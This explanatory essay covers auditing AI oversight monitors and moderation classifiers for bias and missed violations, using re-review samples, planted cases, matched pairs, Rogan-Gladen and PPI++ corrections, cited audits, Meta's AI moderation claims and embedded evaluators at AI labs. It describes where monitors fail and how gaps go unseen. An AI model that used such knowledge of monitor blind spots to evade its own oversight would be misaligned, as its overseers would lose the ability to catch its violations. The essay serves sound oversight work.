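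Scrutiny can also reduce bias. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* examines professional basketball referees, whose racial bias received wide media coverage in May 2007 after an academic study. The bias continued after the period the study covered but disappeared after the media coverage. The referees may have changed voluntarily or under pressure from the league, or the players may have adapted. Basketball referees make their calls in public, but reviewers often write the only record of their decisions. If a gap disappears from an oversight log after an audit, the auditor also has to check whether the reviewers changed their decisions or only what they recorded.

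## Checking decisions against independent evidence

To find out whether reviewers changed their decisions or only their records, an auditor needs evidence that those reviewers did not produce. Someone else can review a random sample of cases without seeing the original decisions. The company can also plant cases with known answers in the queue. Both methods measure how often an overseer is wrong. The auditor can also compare decisions on pairs of cases that differ only in group membership, which shows whether membership changes the decision even if nobody knows which decision is right.

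### Reviewing a random sample again

In the running example, the monitor left 9,742 of group A's 10,000 actions unflagged, and 40 of those broke a rule. Suppose the company draws 500 of the 9,742 at random, has people review them carefully, and finds no violation. That does not mean the monitor missed nothing. If a share *m* of the unflagged actions were violations, the chance of finding none in 500 would be (1 − *m*)^500, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.6%. Up to about 58 misses therefore remain plausible. Reviewers had confirmed 160 of the monitor's flags, so its sensitivity could be as low as

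$$\frac{160}{160 + 58} \approx 73\%$$

This is still much better than the log alone, which would be equally consistent with a monitor that caught only 40% of violations. Such a monitor would have missed 240 violations. A sample of 500 would contain about 12 of them on average, and would have about a three in a million chance of containing none.

With 40 misses in the log, a sample of 500 would contain two on average and none about 12% of the time. If reviewers found two, the best estimate of sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 97%.

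If the monitor records scores, the company can concentrate on the more suspicious cases. Suppose 742 of the unflagged actions scored above 0.10 and 9,000 scored lower, and reviewers read 250 from each group. If they find ten violations in the higher-scoring group and none in the lower, the higher group probably contains about 30 violations, but the lower group could plausibly contain up to 107. Concentrating on high scores therefore gives a good estimate of borderline misses but is a poor check for violations that the monitor does not detect at all.

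The company should mix some flagged actions into the sample so that reviewers don't know which ones the monitor passed. Reviewers' mistakes matter too, because real misses are so rare. A reviewer who mistakes 1% of innocent actions for violations would report five false misses in a sample of 500, which scales up to 97 across the whole log. That would reduce the estimated sensitivity of a monitor that correctly flagged all 160 violations from 100% to 62%. A second person should therefore confirm every apparent miss.

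### Planted cases and matched pairs

Measuring sensitivity takes much less work with planted cases, because every planted violation helps measure it. If the company plants 200 violations and the monitor flags 160, its sensitivity on them is 80%, with an interval of about 74% to 85%. The company can also plant innocent transcripts with a false flag and a persuasive explanation attached, to test whether human reviewers defer to the monitor. The log should mark planted cases in a field that overseers cannot see, so that nobody later counts them as real misconduct.

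A test with planted violations measures sensitivity only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose half of real violations are obvious and half are subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 80%. If obvious violations make up 90% of the planted cases because staff find them easier to invent, the test will show 92%. Overseers may also recognise artificial cases and treat them differently.

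*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sentences that differed only in their words for identity groups to test five commercial services that detect hate speech. It used about 25,700 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,200 pairs made from real posts. In every service and sample, words for LGBTQIA+ people received higher hate scores on average than words for the majority group. Words for Latinx people usually received slightly lower scores than "white". OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

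The main advantage of this method over comparing error rates is that it works without correct labels and even when one group's posts include more borderline cases. But the two versions must mean the same thing apart from the group, which is hard to arrange when a sentence alludes to a stereotype.

Swapping one word can also miss bias that works through other words. Google's service wrongly flagged a great deal of harmless text about Muslims, yet swapping the identity word made little difference. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service may have reacted to related words such as "Islam". In the running example, an auditor might translate a polished English request into equally polished text in group B's language and find that the monitor treats both the same. If the monitor's fault is that it treats awkward phrasing as suspicious, this test would miss it because neither version is awkward.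 It would be better to compare a fluent and a slightly awkward version of the same request in the same language.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Once an auditor knows a monitor's error rates, the flag rate can be converted into an estimate of how often people really break the rule. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With flag rate *F*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the base rate is

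$$b = \frac{F - f}{s - f}$$

This is the earlier formula for the flag rate, solved for *b*. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the running example gives

$$\text{Group A: } \frac{2.58 - 1}{80 - 1} = 2.0\% \qquad \text{Group B: } \frac{4.16 - 1}{80 - 1} = 4.0\%$$

These are the true base rates, which the log did not contain.

In practice, the error rates are estimates too. If the auditor measures them on 1,000 innocent cases and 200 violations, the interval for group A's base rate runs from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, and about three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. When violations are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into innocent cases.

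*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same correction for AI models that grade other models' answers. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would score a model that is right half the time at 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time at 87%. In simulations with such a judge, confidence intervals around the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

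If people have to label some cases anyway, they could estimate the answer from those labels alone, without the judge. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% of each before the corrected estimate can beat the one from human labels alone. None of the seven AI judges the researchers tested was good enough on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though one was good enough on an easier set of questions.

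In the running example, too, using the monitor gives a slightly less precise estimate of the base rate than human review alone. Suppose people review 1,000 random actions from group A. Counting the violations gives the base rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. Using the same reviews to estimate the monitor's error rates, then applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to all the other actions, gives a margin of about 1.0 points.

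A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same reviews. It starts with the monitor's overall flag rate and subtracts the average error found in the reviewed sample. If the monitor flagged 26 of the 1,000 actions and people found 20 violations, the flag rate is 0.6 points too high, so the estimate for group A is 2.58% − 0.6 points, or about 2%. A refined version, PPI++, weights the monitor's decisions by how well they match the reviewers' verdicts. In this example, it would reduce the margin of error to about 0.65 points.

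Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also tested the methods on about 1,400 Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the human votes as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them nearly useless. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

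That advantage depends on the labelled cases being a random sample of the cases under study. Suppose the auditor labels only group A's actions, where the flag rate is 0.58 percentage points above the base rate, and subtracts that difference from group B's flag rate. The estimate for group B is then 3.6%, but the true figure is 4%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 4%, because it requires only that the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate be the same in both groups. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

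### When error rates do not carry over

Equal error rates are exactly what an auditor looking for bias should not assume. Let the monitor's false positive rate be 3% in group B, as in the earlier example of a biased monitor, so that it flags 608 actions there. If the auditor still assumes 1%, the estimate for group B becomes

$$\frac{6.08 - 1}{80 - 1} = 6.4\%$$

The true base rate is 4%. The monitor flags innocent users in group B, and the correction treats those errors as evidence that the group breaks more rules. A company that believed the corrected figure might watch group B more closely.

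Checking the flags would expose the mistake. If 6.4% of group B's actions really broke a rule, about 85% of the group's flags would be correct, but reviewers would find that only 53% are. With the right false positive rate, the formula again gives 4% as the share of actions that broke a rule.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

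| Gemma 3's estimated lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −13 points | −12 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33 (−49 to −19) | −22 (−34 to −12) |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate correction for each | 0 (−64 to +53) | −7 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each | +15 (+6 to +24) | +14 (+4 to +22) |

The shared correction increased the error in the raw scores and produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Separate corrections avoided the false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead.

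Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *J* is the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen correction, so when it is small, the correction magnifies every error. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Either the low value or the large difference was reason enough not to use a shared correction. But this check can miss a problem, as it did on mathematics questions. The two models were almost equally accurate there, and the difference in *J* was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

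*J* is a particularly weak warning when violations are rare. In the running example, tripling group B's false positive rate from 1% to 3% lowers *J* only from 0.79 to 0.77, but makes the estimated base rate 60% too high. An auditor of a monitor should compare the false positive rates directly, using separately labelled cases from each group.

### Error rates by group on labelled text

Outsiders who can't see a company's log can still test its monitor by sending it text that people have already labelled. Hartmann and colleagues did this with the five services they studied, using over five million queries. The table shows results for two of their four collections of text. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written text that insults groups indirectly, and HateXplain is made up of short posts with more explicit language.

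| Service | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI on hateful ToxiGen texts looks wrong. Its reported accuracy was 70%, and half the texts were hateful, so it must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

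No service had a stable error rate. Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text in ToxiGen and 42% in HateXplain. Suppose an auditor used Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen to estimate how much of a HateXplain sample was hateful, when the true share was half. Perspective would flag about 61% of the sample, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would turn that into an estimate of 255%. The auditor would see that this is impossible, but a smaller difference in error rates could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

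Differences between groups were sometimes very large. One test used 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The services were especially likely to flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and they often missed hateful text about disabled people. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since.

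Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured how often moderation services wrongly flag acceptable text related to different identity groups. They divided the false positive rate for each group by the rate for all acceptable text, so a ratio of 2 means that a service wrongly flags text related to that group twice as often as acceptable text overall. They tested services from OpenAI and Google, Perspective, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. For most of the nine groups, including some majority groups such as white people and men, related text was wrongly flagged more often than other text.

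A high ratio does not always mean many wrong flags, so an auditor should report the rates as well as the ratio. On a collection of mostly film and television plots, OpenAI's service flagged acceptable text about men at five times its overall rate, and Claude did so at three times its own. But OpenAI's overall rate was only 3% and Claude's was 8%, so OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 15% of acceptable text about men and Claude about 25%.

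### Who labelled the labels

These error rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose raters overlook some violations in group B, so that 20 of 1,000 texts labelled harmless break the rule. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 16 of those 20 and about 10 of the other 980. Its measured false positive rate would be 2.6%, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the monitor was harsh on group B. If the raters instead shared the monitor's bias, their labels would hide it.

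Auditors often try to improve labels by keeping only the texts on which every rater agreed, as Hartmann and colleagues did for some of their tests. This removes many wrong labels but also the hard cases, so error rates measured on the remaining texts may be lower than those in real use. It also discards disagreement that may reflect real differences between raters.

Instead of paying raters to judge their film and television plots, Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot summary as acceptable if the film or programme was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. A summary is usually milder than the film, so this is a reasonable way to find text that should pass but would be a bad way to find violations. The researchers did not use it to find violations.

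An age rating does not show whether content breaks a company's rule. Many of the wrongly flagged summaries described shootings or other violence. In a sample of 50 from the generative AI collections, violence appeared in 32 of Claude's wrong flags and 29 of OpenAI's. If a service's rule forbids graphic violence and the rating board allows some of it, the service may have applied its own rule correctly. The audit would then show that the rule is stricter than film ratings, not that the monitor made an error. Auditors should record which rule the labels represent before counting disagreements as mistakes.

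Developers can also train on public labels, which makes those labels a weaker test. One of the collections inserts different identity words into the same short phrases, and OpenAI had trained its service on similar material. On that collection, the service produced almost no excess flags for most groups, but still produced a large excess for text about LGBT people. Good results on a familiar test may not carry over to new text, so a company should keep some of its labelled cases secret from the people who build its monitors.

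### Whether bias tests agree with one another

An auditor also has to choose a test, and the choice can determine which system looks best. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten published or newly built tests of gender bias on the same ten AI models. In one test, the model writes a reference letter. In another, it chooses between equally qualified candidates, and in a third, it picks which worker "she" refers to in a sentence about two workers.

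Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, which consist of direct questions about stereotypes, detected almost none because the models had learned to give neutral answers. But the eight did not agree on which models were more biased. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the tests rank the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings.

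The tests seem to rank the models differently because they measure different things. Tests that forced a choice mostly favoured women, for example, while free writing tended to follow male stereotypes. The models may also have been too similar to rank, since most tests gave different rankings when the researchers split the questions into two halves. To check this, the researchers added six older or smaller models, which differed more. Several tests then became more consistent between halves, one of them rising from 0.39 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between tests did not improve, even among the six added models alone.

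The study's main comparison included only nine models, so it could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and the tests measured how models write and choose, not how they monitor others.

Audits of moderation services conflict in the same way. OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps in flag rates in Achara and Chhabra's audit, but Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased on matched pairs. A company choosing a monitor should therefore test for the error it wants to avoid, on the kind of material it expects to see, and distrust any general ranking of fairness.

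### Meta's claim about its AI moderators

Meta has been replacing human moderators with AI systems on Facebook and its other platforms. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstood nuance and removed posts they should have left up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both figures had already appeared in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so the tests may not have been very recent.

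The claim could be true, but it is too vague to evaluate because it doesn't explain what counts as a mistake. Suppose 400 posts in a sample break the rules, and human moderators find 300 of them but also remove 100 posts that break no rules.

| | Humans | AI, if "mistakes" means wrong removals | AI, if "mistakes" also includes misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 300 | 330 | 330 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 70 | 70 |
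| Innocent posts removed | 100 | 87 | 104 |
| Total errors | 200 | 157 | 174 |

Both versions of the AI find 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes. But in the last column, the AI removes more innocent posts than the humans did, which is what the employees complained about.

An average can also hide worse results for some users. If humans made 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in others, and the AI made 720 and 150, the AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the less common languages. This matters because the employees said that the AI had particular trouble with languages other than English. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They report in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta expected its AI to work in 98% of the languages people use online.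 They thought the plans could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, if the systems met Meta's goals. Error rates for each language would show whether the systems have met them.

A convincing test would give the same random sample of posts to the AI and to human moderators. Independent reviewers would then judge each post without knowing who had decided what, and Meta would publish wrong removals and misses separately, by language and type of rule, with margins of error. Meta has enough posts for the large sample this would need, but people would have to label them. If humans make mistakes on 2% of posts, detecting a 13% reduction in mistakes with 80% power takes about 43,000 posts for each side when the two sides judge different posts. Using the same posts for both should reduce that number.

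Meta should also describe the human moderators it compares with AI. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some review teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. An AI can more easily outperform moderators who are short of time than the same moderators with a normal workload. Meta also says that users can appeal, but appeals cover only the mistakes that somebody contests.

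### Access to internal logs

Outside auditors usually cannot do such a test. Hartmann and colleagues could send text to the five services and read the scores, but they could not see the models, the training data or the decisions that customers made with the scores. Most of the companies didn't disclose the date of the model they were running. Because of query limits, part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests. This kind of access is enough to test with labelled text and matched pairs, but auditors need the company's own log and transcripts to re-review random decisions, and a way into its queue to plant cases.

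Two AI companies gave some outsiders closer access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's arrangement, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

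These arrangements make a proper audit of an oversight log possible, though neither company has promised one. If the agreed scope lets an assessor read flagged transcripts but not draw a random sample of unflagged ones, the assessor cannot estimate what the monitor missed.

Even narrow redactions can make a result hard to interpret. A company might have good reasons to hide how many transcripts its monitors read or how many an assessor checked, since those numbers could reveal the scale of its business or help an attacker. But suppose reviewers found no missed violations among group A's actions, and the number of unflagged actions they checked is redacted from the report. If they checked 500, the monitor's sensitivity is probably at least 73%, but if they checked 50, it could be as low as 22%.
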